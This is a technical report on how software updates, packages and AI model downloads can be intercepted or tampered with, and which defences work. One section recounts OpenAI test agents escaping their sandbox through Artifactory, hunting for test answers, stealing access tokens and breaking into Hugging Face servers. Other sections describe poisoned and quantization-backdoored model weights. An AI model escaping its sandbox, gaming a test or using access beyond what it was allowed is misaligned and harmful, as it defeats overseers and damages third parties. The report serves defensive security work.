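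| Container images | Yes, by default | Optional | Varies | Varies | Dependent on HTTPS alone; open if the registry is unencrypted | 2025 |
| VS Code extensions from Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Marketplace holds it | Yes | Protected by signature | 2025 |
| Extensions from Cursor's marketplace | Yes | None stopped the altered files | Unclear | Yes | Dependent on HTTPS alone | November 2026 |
| AI assistants with their own updater | Yes | Varies | Varies | Usually | Dependent on HTTPS alone, unless the updater checks a signature | 2025 |
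| Installation scripts from the web | Usually | No | No key | No | Dependent on HTTPS alone | 2025 |
| Notepad++ 8.9.2 and later | Yes | Yes | Not published | No | Protected by signature | Early 2026 |
| AMD's repaired tools | Yes | Not found in testing | Unclear | Varies | Dependent on HTTPS alone | June 2026 |
| Firmware through Windows or Linux update services | Yes | Yes | Yes | Varies | Protected by signature | 2025 |
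| Sogou 16.10 and later | Yes, for the repaired requests | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Dependent on HTTPS alone | October 2026 |
| Older Sogou, and vulnerable versions of QQ and WPS Office | No | Not effectively | Not relevant | Yes | Open to interception in some configurations | October 2026 |

An attacker who can only intercept traffic therefore cannot compromise most of the tools that an AI developer uses every day. But many of these tools have no second protection if HTTPS fails, for instance because someone has fraudulently obtained a certificate.

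### Home, hotel and company networks

A compromised home router gives an attacker the same position as a compromised office router, and the home router is usually unmonitored. This matters most for programs that are already open to interception. Signed updates remain safe, as do updates that rely on HTTPS, as long as the computer checks certificates properly.

Login pages at hotels and airports often interrupt a computer's first connections, so travellers get used to warnings and to following instructions from the network. Microsoft found in 2025 that Secret Blizzard, the Russian group that intercepted embassies' traffic in Moscow, used such a page to persuade people to install malware posing as Kaspersky software. The malware could add a root certificate to the computer. Programs that use the computer's list of trusted authorities would then accept the attackers' certificates, and the attackers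 could intercept their updates if HTTPS was the only protection. Separately signed updates, including the apt index, would remain protected unless the malware also tampered with the programs that check the signatures.

Many companies deliberately add a root certificate to their computers. Their proxy decrypts employees' web traffic, inspects it for malware or leaks, and encrypts it again with a certificate that those computers trust. The proxy, or an attacker who takes it over, can then change any package sent through a channel that depends on HTTPS. The proxy must check the real server's certificate properly, because the employee's computer no longer sees it.

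These proxies also make installations fail in some programming tools, which have their own list of trusted authorities and reject the company's certificate. A developer may turn off certificate checks to get around this. But the setting stays on the laptop, so the tool will also accept an attacker's certificate on a hotel network. Recent versions of pip avoid some of these failures by using the operating system's list.

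Company package mirrors can also change how exposed developers are. A mirror may store approved copies of packages, which reduces downloads from the internet. But if developers reach it over HTTP, or mark it as trusted without checking its certificate, anyone who controls a device on the office network may be able to replace the packages. Attackers don't always need to control the office's real router, because Spellbinder can turn an infected office computer into a false one.

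### Malicious packages from genuine registries

If a registry contains a malicious package, HTTPS can deliver it intact. This problem is separate from interception, and AI developers have seen many more public examples of it.

Sometimes attackers create the package themselves, so they don't need to intercept a download. In October 2026 a fake start-up programme called Apex Accelerator used npm packages to install password-stealing malware on Windows and a backdoor on Macs. The Hacker News' *Fake Web3 Accelerator Uses npm Packages to Spread Malware* (2026) reports that the packages also redirected AI agents' requests to the attackers' services. The attackers could probably read the code and documents in those requests.

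An abandoned or unused name can serve the same purpose. The VS Code-based AI editors Cursor, Windsurf, Google Antigravity and Trae recommended some extensions that existed in Microsoft's marketplace but not in Open VSX, the registry the editors used. According to Cybersecurity Help's *AI-powered VS Code forks expose developers to extension supply chain risks*, the security company Koi found that attackers could claim the missing names. A developer who followed the editor's recommendation could then have installed an attacker's extension.

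Attackers can also take over an existing project. The Eclipse Foundation's *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) confirmed that developers had accidentally published a small number of tokens, the secret codes that let them release extensions. Anyone who found a token might have been able to alter its extension. In another case, a hacker used a developer's GitHub account to replace the released copies of OVHcloud's command-line program with malware that steals passwords and keys. Researchers found that the account had been compromised since March, according to Kovacs's *Hijacked Developer Account Used to Plant Stealer in OVHcloud CLI* (2026).

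A signature could have exposed the replaced OVHcloud files if the hacker couldn't reach the signing key and users' computers checked the signature. At Ethersphere, a cryptocurrency software project, attackers abused the project's own release process to publish malicious versions of two programs, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Compromise Ethersphere's bee-js and Swarm Desktop to Deliver Wallet-Stealing Malware* (2026). A signature would have helped less there, because a release process that signs whatever it builds will also sign malware.

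## Downloading models and datasets

An AI model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training produced, plus small files that describe how to use them. Developers usually download other people's models from a public hub. Hugging Face, an American company, runs the best-known hub, which also hosts datasets. A program called a client fetches the files, often when a script requests a model by name, so the developer may never see a web page or an installer.

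### From the hub to a running model

Hugging Face's client downloads and opens a model in roughly six steps:

1. It looks up the hub's address in DNS, connects over HTTPS and checks the server's certificate.
2. It requests the list of files in the model's repository. Unless the user names another version, it takes the latest commit, or saved state, on the repository's main branch.
3. For each file, the hub sends the size and a hash. Hugging Face's *Downloading files* explains that large files have a SHA-256 hash and small ones the older SHA-1.
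4. Small files come from the hub itself. For a large file, the client gets a list of pieces with temporary web addresses, downloads them from a separate storage host and joins them together.
5. The client saves the file in a local cache, under the hash that the hub supplied.
6. A loading program, such as Hugging Face's Transformers library, reads the description, builds the model in memory and fills in the weights.

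An attacker who falsifies the DNS answer for the hub or the storage host still needs a valid certificate for that name.

The storage system, Xet, identifies pieces of files and whole files by their hashes, which lets similar files share pieces (*An introduction to XET, Hugging Face's storage system (part 1)*, 2026). The hashes could also expose altered data, and IETF's *XET* (2025), a draft technical standard, lists integrity checks among their uses. But Hugging Face's *Download Protocol* requires only a length check and doesn't mention comparing the finished file with its hash. A length check can't detect altered weights, because a 16-bit weight takes up two bytes whatever its value. The temporary addresses contain signatures, but these only authorise the download and don't cover the file's contents.

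The client also behaves like an automatic updater. Even if the newest version of a file is already cached, each call normally checks the hub for a newer one, according to Hugging Face's *Environment variables*. A script that runs every night can therefore start using a changed model without anyone deciding to update it. If the hub doesn't answer within ten seconds, the client uses the cached copy, so an interceptor can keep a computer on an old version by blocking the hub's replies.

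By default, the client sends a logged-in user's access token with its requests. An attacker who impersonated the hub would also get the token, and might be able to use it to change the victim's own models.

### How Ollama downloads a model

Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, downloads them from its own registry much as Docker downloads container images. It first fetches a manifest that lists the model's parts, including the weights and settings, with a SHA-256 hash for each. It then downloads the parts and checks their hashes against the manifest.

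According to Ollama's documentation, this hash check is a normal part of every download. It detects a damaged file more reliably than a length check would. But the manifest comes from the same registry and has no signature, so someone who could forge the registry's replies could supply matching hashes, as TheWizards did for Tencent QQ. Ollama uses HTTPS unless the user allows an insecure connection, which its documentation recommends only for people downloading from their own library during development.

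Both clients depend on HTTPS alone in normal use.

### What each hash proves

A hash that arrives with a model shows that the transfer was complete. If the file came from a different server than the hash, the hash can also reveal some tampering. For example, an attacker with a fraudulent certificate for the storage host but not for the hub could replace the weights but not the hash, so a client that checked the file against the hash would detect the change.

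Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)* describes a separate command that compares local files with the checksums on the hub. Someone who downloaded a model at a hotel could run the command later on a network they trust to detect a file replaced at the hotel. The command wouldn't detect a file that an attacker had replaced on the hub itself, because the hub would supply the new file's checksum.

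Users can also pin a version by giving the full hash of a commit. Without a pin, they get the latest upload, whether it came from the publisher or from someone using the publisher's stolen token. A commit's hash depends on the contents of all its files, so changing any file changes the hash. Git, the version-control system behind the hub's repositories, checks the hashes when it copies a repository, and its extension for large files checks the hashes of those files.

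Hugging Face's client requests the files for a pinned commit from the hub, and its documentation doesn't describe recomputing the commit's hash. If the client doesn't recompute it, an attacker who can forge the hub's replies could return different files for that commit.

The surest check is to record each file's SHA-256 hash beforehand and compute it again after the download.

| Check | Detects a damaged file | Detects a swap in transit if HTTPS fails | Detects a file replaced on the hub |
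|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Only if the length changed | No | No |
| Hash from the hub, during the download | Yes | Only if the hash came over a connection the attacker doesn't control | No |
| Hash from the hub, checked later on a trusted network | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pinned commit, with Hugging Face's client | Not by itself | Not reliably | A new commit has no effect, but a hub that serves false files could still deceive the client |
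| SHA-256 recorded beforehand and computed again | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Like a lock file, a recorded hash doesn't help if the first download was already malicious.

### Files that run code when they load

Many older models come as pickle files, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding the saved object. One kind of instruction calls a Python function, so an attacker can write a file that starts a program as soon as someone loads it. This would give a spy the same result as a hijacked update.

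PyTorch, the most widely used library for building models, has long saved weights as pickles. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, it has accepted only a restricted set of instructions by default when loading them. In earlier versions, where this restricted mode was optional, a malicious file could run code despite the restrictions (CVE-2025-32434). Another flaw in the restricted mode allowed a malicious file to corrupt memory and possibly run code, until version 2.10 fixed it in January 2026 (CVE-2026-24747).

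Some repositories also openly include Python files, which the loader needs because the model has an unusual design. Transformers runs these files only if the user allows it through the trust_remote_code setting. vLLM, a popular program for serving models, could run such code even when the user had refused. Its developers fixed this for one type of model in version 0.11.1 (CVE-2025-66448) and fixed a broader form of the problem in version 0.14.0 (CVE-2026-22807).

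Hugging Face developed the safetensors format to replace pickle. A safetensors file starts with a list of the name, shape and position of each block of numbers in the file, followed by the numbers themselves. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so a file can't make a correctly working loader run code.

The format protects only the weights file, and several ways around it remain:

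- The repository can still contain Python files, which run if the user has allowed remote code.
- Some loaders use safetensors when it is available and otherwise fall back to pickle. An attacker who controls the file list could leave out the safetensors file and offer a pickle. Users can prevent this by telling the loader to accept only safetensors.
- The loader itself may have a bug. In 2025 the security company Sonar reported that a malicious model file could run code in Ollama before version 0.7.0, although the file format, GGUF, isn't meant to contain programs.
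- Nothing in the format shows who made the weights or whether anyone has changed them.

### Weights that load normally but behave differently

An attacker can also change what the model does without tampering with the loading process. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security edited an open model, GPT-J-6B, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. The altered model's accuracy on a standard benchmark differed from the original's by only 0.1%, so a user who tested it before deploying it would probably not have noticed the change.

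Later research produced more dangerous changes. Sharif's draft specification for signing models cites an "88.7% success rate" for attacks on quantized models, whose weights are rounded to make the files smaller. The figure appears to come from *Mind the Gap*, a 2025 paper by Egashira and colleagues at ETH Zurich. There it measures how much more often the quantized model wrote insecure code than the unrounded one did, which isn't quite a success rate.

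The attack works because different numbers can round to the same value. Suppose rounding keeps one decimal place, so 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. The attacker trains a model that misbehaves when one weight is 0.3, then moves the full-precision weight to a value between 0.25 and 0.35 at which the model behaves well. Anyone who tests the full-precision model sees nothing wrong, but rounding brings the bad behaviour back. A real attack does this with a very large number of weights at once.

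An interceptor wouldn't need this trick, because they could send the misbehaving weights directly. But they would need to prepare an altered copy of the particular model the victim requests. Altered weights also don't give an attacker control of the computer the way a backdoor does, so a group that wants documents and passwords would probably prefer a file that runs code. Altered weights make more sense for an attacker who wants to influence what the model writes, such as the code it suggests to a company's programmers.

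### Mirrors, plain HTTP and old software

Hugging Face's client downloads from the company's own hub by default, but users can set a different address. Companies use this setting to direct downloads to an internal copy, and individuals use it to reach unofficial mirrors. These mirrors are especially popular in mainland China, where Hugging Face's site has been unreachable without a workaround since 2023. For a download from a mirror, HTTPS proves only that the client has reached the mirror. Whoever runs the mirror, or breaks into it, can change the files and their hashes together, and may also receive the user's access token.

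Internal copies often have a different weakness. Pulp is an open-source program for running software mirrors, and its examples for directing Hugging Face's client to a Pulp server use plain HTTP addresses. Administrators can use HTTPS instead, but if they copy the examples, the channel will have no encryption or signatures. An attacker on the office network can then replace the file list, the hashes and the weights, as with a package mirror reached over HTTP. This setup is open to interception by the standards used for the other channels.

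Disabling certificate checks, as some developers do to get past a company proxy, has the same effect on a connection to the real hub.

Old software is a bigger problem after a download than during it. Hugging Face replaced its client's transfer code in version 1.0, but some users can't easily upgrade because version 4 of Transformers requires the older client, according to Hugging Face's *huggingface_hub v1.0*. The older client also uses HTTPS, so using it doesn't expose the download to an interceptor. An old copy of PyTorch or vLLM is more dangerous because it may run code from a file that a current version would reject.

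Caching servers can also have flaws. Many companies use JFrog's Artifactory to fetch outside packages and keep copies for their developers. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI found that a specially written request could make Artifactory fetch a container image from one place and store it under the name of a different, trusted image (CVE-2026-66384). The company says the agents did this on OpenAI's own server, but it found no sign that any other computer then used the false image. OpenAI reported the flaws its agents had found to JFrog and helped test the fixes. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) points out that the notes for Artifactory 7.161.15 list eight flaws.

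### The break-in at Hugging Face

The same agents also broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The test computers were not supposed to have internet access, but the agents got it through Artifactory. OpenAI (2026) concluded that the agents were looking for the test's solutions, guessing that Hugging Face might store them.

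The agents found 14 Hugging Face users' access tokens in a public dataset on the hub and confirmed that the accounts had permission to make changes. They then uploaded datasets designed to attack the servers that process new data:

1. One dataset told the server to read part of its data from another file. The agents pointed it at the server's own files, and the server returned passwords and keys.
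2. Another contained a template, a piece of text that the server fills in automatically. The agents hid a command in the template, and the server ran it.
3. The agents ran code on 41 production servers, gained full control of at least one, and obtained administrator-level access to a connected group of machines.
4. Using a stolen key, they changed one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and proposed adding the change to the company's software. The proposal was closed before anyone merged or released it.

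The agents controlled the servers by putting commands in a public dataset, which a script on each server checked every five seconds. An observer on the network would have seen only encrypted connections to Hugging Face, much as Blackwood's NSPX30 appeared to be contacting Baidu.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the company had found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets and had verified that its published packages were clean. The company's later timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), said that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets that seemed related to the test.

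These findings are credible, partly because the agents wanted test answers and had little reason to alter anyone's model. Hugging Face also stores large files under their hashes, so an investigator can recompute a file's hash to check whether anyone has changed it. But finding no evidence of tampering isn't the same as verifying every public model. Dubach makes a similar distinction about the company's software in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, noting that the agents had obtained permission to change it but that Hugging Face found no unauthorised change that had shipped.

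An attacker with different aims might have used the 14 tokens to replace models in those users' repositories. Everyone who then downloaded the latest version would have received the altered files from the real hub, over HTTPS, with matching hashes. Users who had pinned an earlier commit would have kept the old version. An attacker with enough control of the hub's servers might have been able to send altered files to them too, but users who checked the files against hashes they had recorded themselves would have noticed the change.

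### Signed models

A publisher's signature could protect a new download even if the user has no earlier hash to compare it with. The main standard for signing models comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of the group's signing tools in April 2025, and *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the formal specification in June.

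Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the tools compute a hash of every file in the model's repository and list the hashes in a manifest, which the publisher signs. The manifest covers the configuration and any Python files as well as the weights, so a user who checks it can also detect that someone has swapped a safetensors file for a pickle. OpenSSF lets publishers sign with an ordinary key pair, with a self-signed certificate, or through Sigstore, a free signing service. As with signed updates, the user has to know whose signature to expect.

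NVIDIA is the clearest example of a company that signs its models. It has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. But NVIDIA's software for running the models verifies only a checksum automatically. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes the signature check as a separate step that requires extra tools.

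Elsewhere, signing was still at an early stage in 2025. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the standard, described Google's work as prototyping. Hugging Face's and Ollama's clients don't require a signature, so most people who download a model have no signature to check.

Google (2025) described the aim as letting users verify that a model is exactly the one its developers created. This check would stop an attacker from substituting another model on the network or at the hub. It wouldn't help if the developers had used poisoned training data or signed a pickle file containing malware.

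### Known attacks on model downloads

No public report describes anyone hijacking a model download in transit. The tools that China-aligned groups use to hijack updates could also hijack a model download sent over plain HTTP, but the published lists of their targets contain ordinary consumer programs. Few security companies are likely to be looking for altered weights, and a victim might not notice them, so the lack of reports is weaker evidence that no hijacking has happened than it would be for malware.

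In the documented attacks on model users, the attacker uploads a malicious file and the hub delivers it unchanged. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face with pickle files that connected the victim's computer to an attacker's server. The uploader had compressed the files in an unusual way, which kept Hugging Face's scanner from flagging them. ReversingLabs thought the models were more likely a trial than a real attack.

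Attackers can also take over an abandoned name, as they did with the lapsed domain of Sogou Zhuyin. In September 2025 researchers at Palo Alto Networks, another security company, showed that after a publisher deleted its Hugging Face account, someone else could register the same name and upload a malicious model under it. Programs that still requested the old model by name then downloaded the new one. The researchers used this to run their own code on Google's and Microsoft's cloud AI services. Requests pinned to a specific commit would have failed, because the new repository didn't contain that commit.

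## Which defences work on a hostile network

A defence can protect the address an updater receives, the updater's connection, the downloaded file or the network itself. In the table below, "yes" means the defence keeps malware out by itself. An attacker on the route can still block the update, whichever defence is used.

| Defence | False DNS answers from an ISP | Router implant that falsifies DNS | Forged replies inside HTTP | Route hijack with a valid certificate |
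|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted DNS | Yes, with an outside resolver and no fallback | Yes, with an outside resolver and no fallback | No | No |
| DNSSEC | Only if the maker signs its domain and the computer checks | Only if the maker signs its domain and the computer checks | No | Not by itself |
| HTTPS for manifest and file | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| HTTPS with the maker's key pinned | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
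| Code signing, checked by the updater | Yes, except for old releases | Yes, except for old releases | Yes, except for old releases | Yes, except for old releases |
| The Update Framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Company VPN | Yes, if DNS uses it too | Yes, for a router outside the office | Yes, if the attacker is on the employee's side | No |
| Router maintenance | No | Makes it less likely | Only if the attacker needs that router | No |

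### Encrypted DNS and DNSSEC

Encrypted DNS and DNSSEC protect the address that a DNS lookup returns, so they can't help when that address is already correct, as it was in the Blackwood and Virtualizor attacks.

PlushDaemon's router implant would miss encrypted DNS queries, but the encryption has to cover the whole computer. Many people turn it on only in their browser, which does not protect a typing program whose updater uses the operating system's DNS settings.

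DNSSEC uses a chain of signatures. The computer or its resolver starts with a built-in public key for the root of DNS. That key verifies the key for .example, which verifies the key for quillpad.example, which in turn verifies the signature on the update server's address. If Quillpad's maker hasn't signed its domain, as most owners of .com domains haven't, the chain stops and the computer can't distinguish a false address from a real one.

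DNSSEC protects against answers altered between the resolver and the user's computer only if the computer checks them itself, and few do. In the attack that Volexity investigated, Evasive Panda altered answers on their way from Google's and Cloudflare's public resolvers to the victim. Both resolvers check DNSSEC, but a false answer inserted after their check would still have reached the victim's computer.

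Singapore's regulator, IMDA, put DNSSEC first among six recommendations after that attack. The six don't include encrypted DNS, HTTPS or signed updates. IMDA also recommends flushing stored DNS answers periodically, which removes a false answer but doesn't stop a compromised provider from supplying it again. It also advises storing answers for less time. False answers then disappear sooner, but a resolver that keeps answers for five minutes instead of a day may repeat a lookup up to 288 times a day, and each lookup gives the attacker another chance to supply a false answer.

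### Pinned keys and certificate requests

HTTPS stops the first three attacks in the table if the updater checks certificates properly. HTTPS did not protect Virtualizor's customers because the attacker had obtained a genuine certificate.

Pinning closes that gap by building the public key of the maker's own server into the updater, which then refuses any certificate that contains a different key. The Virtualizor attacker had a certificate for the right name but not Softaculous's private key, so a pinned updater would have broken off the connection. Some programs pin only the certificate authority, which wouldn't protect a maker that uses Let's Encrypt from an attacker who also uses it.

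If a software maker loses the pinned key, its customers can no longer get updates, so a careful maker also pins a spare key and stores it elsewhere. Pinning also stops the updater from working behind a company proxy that decrypts traffic.

A software maker can also make the false certificate harder to get. A CAA record in DNS lists the authorities that may issue certificates for a domain, and with Let's Encrypt the owner can also name the only account that may request them. If Softaculous had published a record naming the account, Let's Encrypt would have refused the Virtualizor attacker's request, unless the attacker had also diverted queries to Softaculous's DNS servers. DNSSEC would protect the record even then, which is why the table has "not by itself". Stricter route authorisations would probably have helped too, but only Hetzner could have published those.

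### VPNs and router maintenance

A company VPN encrypts all traffic between a laptop and the company's network, so a hotel router or a home internet provider can't read or alter it. To save capacity, many companies send only traffic for their own systems through the VPN. Software updates then travel outside it, and the DNS queries for them may too.

Even a VPN that carries all of an employee's traffic only moves the exposure to the company's own router and internet provider, where an attacker can intercept every employee's unencrypted updates at once. That may still be worthwhile, because a company can monitor one connection much more closely than 500 homes. Consumer VPNs are a poorer choice. Two of the groups that hijack updates, PlushDaemon and SlippyNunchucks, have also put malware in VPN programs.

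ESET thinks PlushDaemon gets into routers through software flaws and weak passwords. Router owners can address both by installing firmware updates, replacing models that no longer get them, setting a new password and switching off administration from the internet. These steps don't stop an attacker at the internet provider, or TheWizards' Spellbinder, which turns an infected office computer into a false router. However, many office network switches have a setting called RA Guard that blocks Spellbinder's false router announcements.

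### The Update Framework

Code signing protects the file in all four attacks, but an ordinary signature stays valid on old releases, and anyone who steals the key can sign anything. The Update Framework (TUF), a design that grew out of academic research published in 2010, addresses both weaknesses by dividing the signing among several keys.

Suppose the maker of Quillpad, the invented note-taking program, adopts it. TUF defines four roles, and the maker chooses the numbers:

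| Role | What its file contains | Signatures needed | Where the keys are | Expires after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys for every role | 3 of 5 | Offline, with five people | 1 year |
| Targets | The size and hash of each release | 2 of 3 | Offline | 3 months |
| Snapshot | The version number of the current targets file | 1 | Release server | 7 days |
| Timestamp | The version number and hash of the current snapshot file | 1 | Update server | 1 day |

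The updater comes with a copy of the root file. To check for a new release, it works through the roles:

1. It looks for a newer root file. It accepts one only with three signatures from the old root keys and three from the new ones, so a thief can't simply introduce new keys.
2. It downloads the timestamp file and checks the signature, the expiry date and that the version number hasn't gone down.
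3. It downloads the snapshot file named there and makes the same checks.
4. It downloads the targets file, which needs two valid signatures and the version number given in the snapshot.
5. It downloads the release and compares its size and hash with the targets file.

apt's signed index already provides some of this, including hashes and, in some repositories, an expiry date.

#### An attacker with the network and one key

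An attacker controls a hotel's router and has stolen the timestamp key, which is a likely target because it sits on a server that uses it every day. A guest's laptop runs Quillpad 4.1 and last accepted snapshot 203. The maker has just released version 4.2, which fixes a security hole and appears in snapshot 204.

The attacker offers malware labelled version 4.3. The updater finds no such release in the targets file, and the attacker can't sign a new targets file without two of the targets keys.

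Next, the attacker tries Quillpad 3.0, a genuine release with a known vulnerability. An old targets file lists it, and snapshot 120 points to that file, so they sign a timestamp naming snapshot 120. The laptop has already accepted snapshot 203, so it rejects the older one.

Hiding the new version works better. Each day the attacker signs a fresh timestamp that names snapshot 203, so the laptop still treats 4.1 as the newest version. But the attacker can't renew the snapshot, which expires at most seven days after the maker signed it. The updater then reports an error. Without the stolen key, the attacker could have hidden the new version for only a day.

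If the attacker had stolen one targets key instead, a forged targets file would have only one of the two valid signatures the updater requires. With ordinary code signing, one stolen key would have been enough to install malware, but here the attacker would need either a second targets key plus the snapshot and timestamp keys, or three of the five root keys.

When the maker discovers the theft, three root keyholders sign a new root file that omits the stolen key. An attacker on the network can withhold this file too, but only until the older files expire.

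Expiry dates depend on the computer's clock. Many computers set their clocks over an unencrypted connection, so an interceptor may be able to turn the time back and get the computer to accept an expired file. TUF also can't protect the first installation, because the root file arrives with the installer. The keyholders must also look after their keys. If Quillpad's five keyholders lose three of their keys, nobody can replace a key again, and every customer has to reinstall by hand.

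In 2020, Python's developers accepted a plan to use TUF for their package registry, but they hadn't put it into operation by 2025. The cost of running it probably explains much of the delay.

### Sigstore and public logs

Many small projects don't sign their software because they would have to guard a key for years. Sigstore, the free signing service that some publishers of AI models use, removes that burden:

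1. The developer logs in with an existing account, such as one at GitHub.
2. Sigstore issues a certificate that names the account and is valid for about ten minutes.
3. The developer's computer signs the software with a new key and then discards the key.
4. Sigstore records the signature in a public log.

A user's computer checks the signature, the account name and the log entry, which shows that the software was signed while the certificate was valid. Checking the account name is essential because anyone can open a free account and get a valid Sigstore signature. A program that accepted every such signature would be no safer than one that accepts any Windows publisher's signature.

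The log makes signatures public, but it doesn't show whether a release is malicious. An attacker who takes over a developer's account could sign malware for a single victim. If the victim's computer accepts only logged signatures, the attacker has to leave a public record, and the developer can get an alert about a release they didn't make. Certificate logs work the same way.

A computer can check that an entry is in the log without downloading the whole log. The log stores its entries in a tree of hashes, in which each hash summarises the two below it. With a billion entries the tree is about 30 levels high, so 30 hashes, less than a kilobyte, can prove that an entry is there. Anyone who keeps a copy of the top hash can also check later that nobody has removed or changed the entries it covers.

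A dishonest log operator could still show the victim one version of the log and everyone else another. Independent observers, called witnesses, can expose this by comparing the summaries they receive. The defence also depends on somebody reading the alerts.

Since 2019, the programming language Go's tools have by default checked each public package against a shared log of hashes, so someone who intercepts a developer's download can't substitute a file that differs from everyone else's. This doesn't require developers to sign their packages, but it also doesn't stop a malicious release that everyone receives.

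### How Flame forged a Microsoft signature

Signatures and logs all depend on mathematics that can fail. Flame's fake Windows updates, discovered in 2012, are the best-documented example.

A signature covers only a document's hash, so it is also valid for any other document with the same hash. With a toy hash that adds up digits, 1234 and 4321 both give 10, so a signature on one is also valid for the other. Real hash functions should make such pairs practically impossible to find, but MD5 no longer does.

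A Microsoft service that automatically issued certificates to companies for managing software licences still used MD5. Flame's makers prepared a harmless certificate that Microsoft's server would sign and another, with the same MD5 hash, that would let its holder sign programs as Microsoft. They had to predict the serial number and time that the server would add, which probably took many attempts. Once the server had signed the harmless certificate, they copied the signature to the other one.

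Microsoft's key never left the company, so guarding it better wouldn't have helped.

The attack was foreseeable, because researchers had publicly used the same weakness to create a false certificate authority in December 2008. Microsoft had moved most of its systems away from MD5, but the attackers exploited one service it had forgotten. After Flame, the company also blocked RSA keys shorter than 1024 bits.

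### What the 2026 results mean for 1024-bit keys

RSA, one of the most common signature methods, has a public key containing a very large number made by multiplying two secret primes. If that number were 3233, anyone could work out that the primes are 53 and 61 and then calculate the private key. The number in a 1024-bit key has about 308 digits, and finding its primes takes an enormous amount of computing.

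Two lines of work in 2026 made such keys look weaker. One is a way to forge signatures without finding the primes. In September researchers used it to forge a 1024-bit signature, after five months of computing that would have taken a single processor core 1,380 years. Schneier (2026) pointed out that the method dated from 2007 and worked only on signatures without padding, the fixed extra data that most software adds before signing. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) reported that the method also lowers the estimated security of 2048-bit and 4096-bit keys in some uses.

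In November two AI agents at Google DeepMind repeated the forgery in 3.2 days, using 391 core-years of computing. The agents wrote about 33,500 lines of code and ran 336 distributed experiments. Most of the saving came from better code and organisation. The test used a simulated signing device. Antipov (2026) summarises the paper, by cryptographers at DeepMind, the University of California San Diego and the French research institute Inria, in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*.

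The paper also weakens Schneier's point about padding. In one common format, padding no longer makes the attack harder if the caller controls at least 65 of the 128 bytes that the device signs. For shorter hashes such as SHA-256, the researchers estimate that their method is about 1,600 times better than the old one, but they haven't run it on keys of a realistic size.

Someone who only intercepts updates can't use this forgery, because it first requires about 4 billion signatures from the maker's signing device on data the attacker chooses. At 1,000 a second, collecting them would take 46 days. The forgery matters more after a break-in, because an attacker who had collected the signatures could decide later what to forge, even after the maker had shut the attacker out. The attack as described doesn't work if the device computes the hash of each message itself.

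Factoring, or finding a key's primes, is the greater danger to old updaters because it needs only the public key, which every copy of the updater contains. Antipov gives the paper's estimate for one 1024-bit key as 500,000 to 1 million core-years. That would take roughly two to three years on 300,000 cores, the most that DeepMind's experiment used.

Graphics processors may speed up factoring. In September Stephen Weis, an Anthropic researcher, used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for them and factored RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number. This took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), and was the second factoring record in 16 days, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). By the standard formula, a 1024-bit number is about 30 times as hard to factor, so the same equipment might need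 about 300 days. This estimate is rough because some steps need much more memory as the numbers grow, but at that speed a government could factor a single valuable key.

DeepMind's second paper describes a way to share much of the work of factoring between keys. The preparation takes about as much computation as factoring one key, and each key then takes about a thirtieth as much. Factoring 100 makers' keys would therefore take about 4.3 times as much computation as factoring one (1 + 100/30). Nobody has implemented the method yet.

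Nobody has published the factors of a 1024-bit RSA key taken from an updater. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure. The American standards agency NIST no longer allows new signatures with 1024-bit keys, but it still allows computers to check old signatures made with them, which is what an old updater does.

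A maker that still supports a program with a short signing key can use that key to sign one last update containing a longer key. Users of an abandoned program should remove it, because an attacker who factored its key could pass the signature check on every copy still in use. If the program also used plain HTTP, the attacker would then only need to intercept its traffic to infect those copies.

Quantum computers raise the same problem for longer keys. According to Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring*, the estimated number of qubits needed to break a 2048-bit key fell from a billion in 2012 to 20 million in 2019. Makers of programs with built-in keys need to plan early, because some copies will miss any update that replaces the key.

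### What an AI developer can do

An AI developer can't fix other companies' updaters, but it can check updates centrally instead of relying on hundreds of laptops to check them separately. The usual way is to run an internal mirror, which downloads each release once, checks it and serves it to everyone over HTTPS.

The mirror should check that the expected publisher signed the release and record its hash. For unsigned software, it can download the file over two unrelated connections, such as the office's and a rented server's abroad, and compare the copies. An attacker on the office router would alter only one. Comparing copies could also have exposed the Notepad++ attack, in which the server sent malware only to chosen visitors. The method is less reliable against a widespread route hijack. If each connection had a 72% chance of diversion, as at the height of the Virtualizor attack, both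 would reach the attacker about half the time (0.72<sup>2</sup>).

Projects can then pin the hashes of their packages, container images and models, so that a build fails if a file changes. For ordinary programs, the company can distribute approved versions through its device-management system and switch off their built-in updaters. It should enforce this on the laptop, because a rule on the office firewall stops applying when the laptop leaves the building.

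Some companies let laptops run only approved programs. The approval has to cover the libraries those programs load, too. Blackwood started a genuine antivirus program and made it load a malicious library, which a rule that checked only the main program's signature would have allowed.

If a company approves 60 programs, each with one release a month, and checking a release takes 20 minutes, its staff would spend 20 hours a month on checks, not counting time spent on problems. If they fall behind, blocking self-updaters makes the company less safe, because its laptops keep known flaws that the updaters would have fixed.

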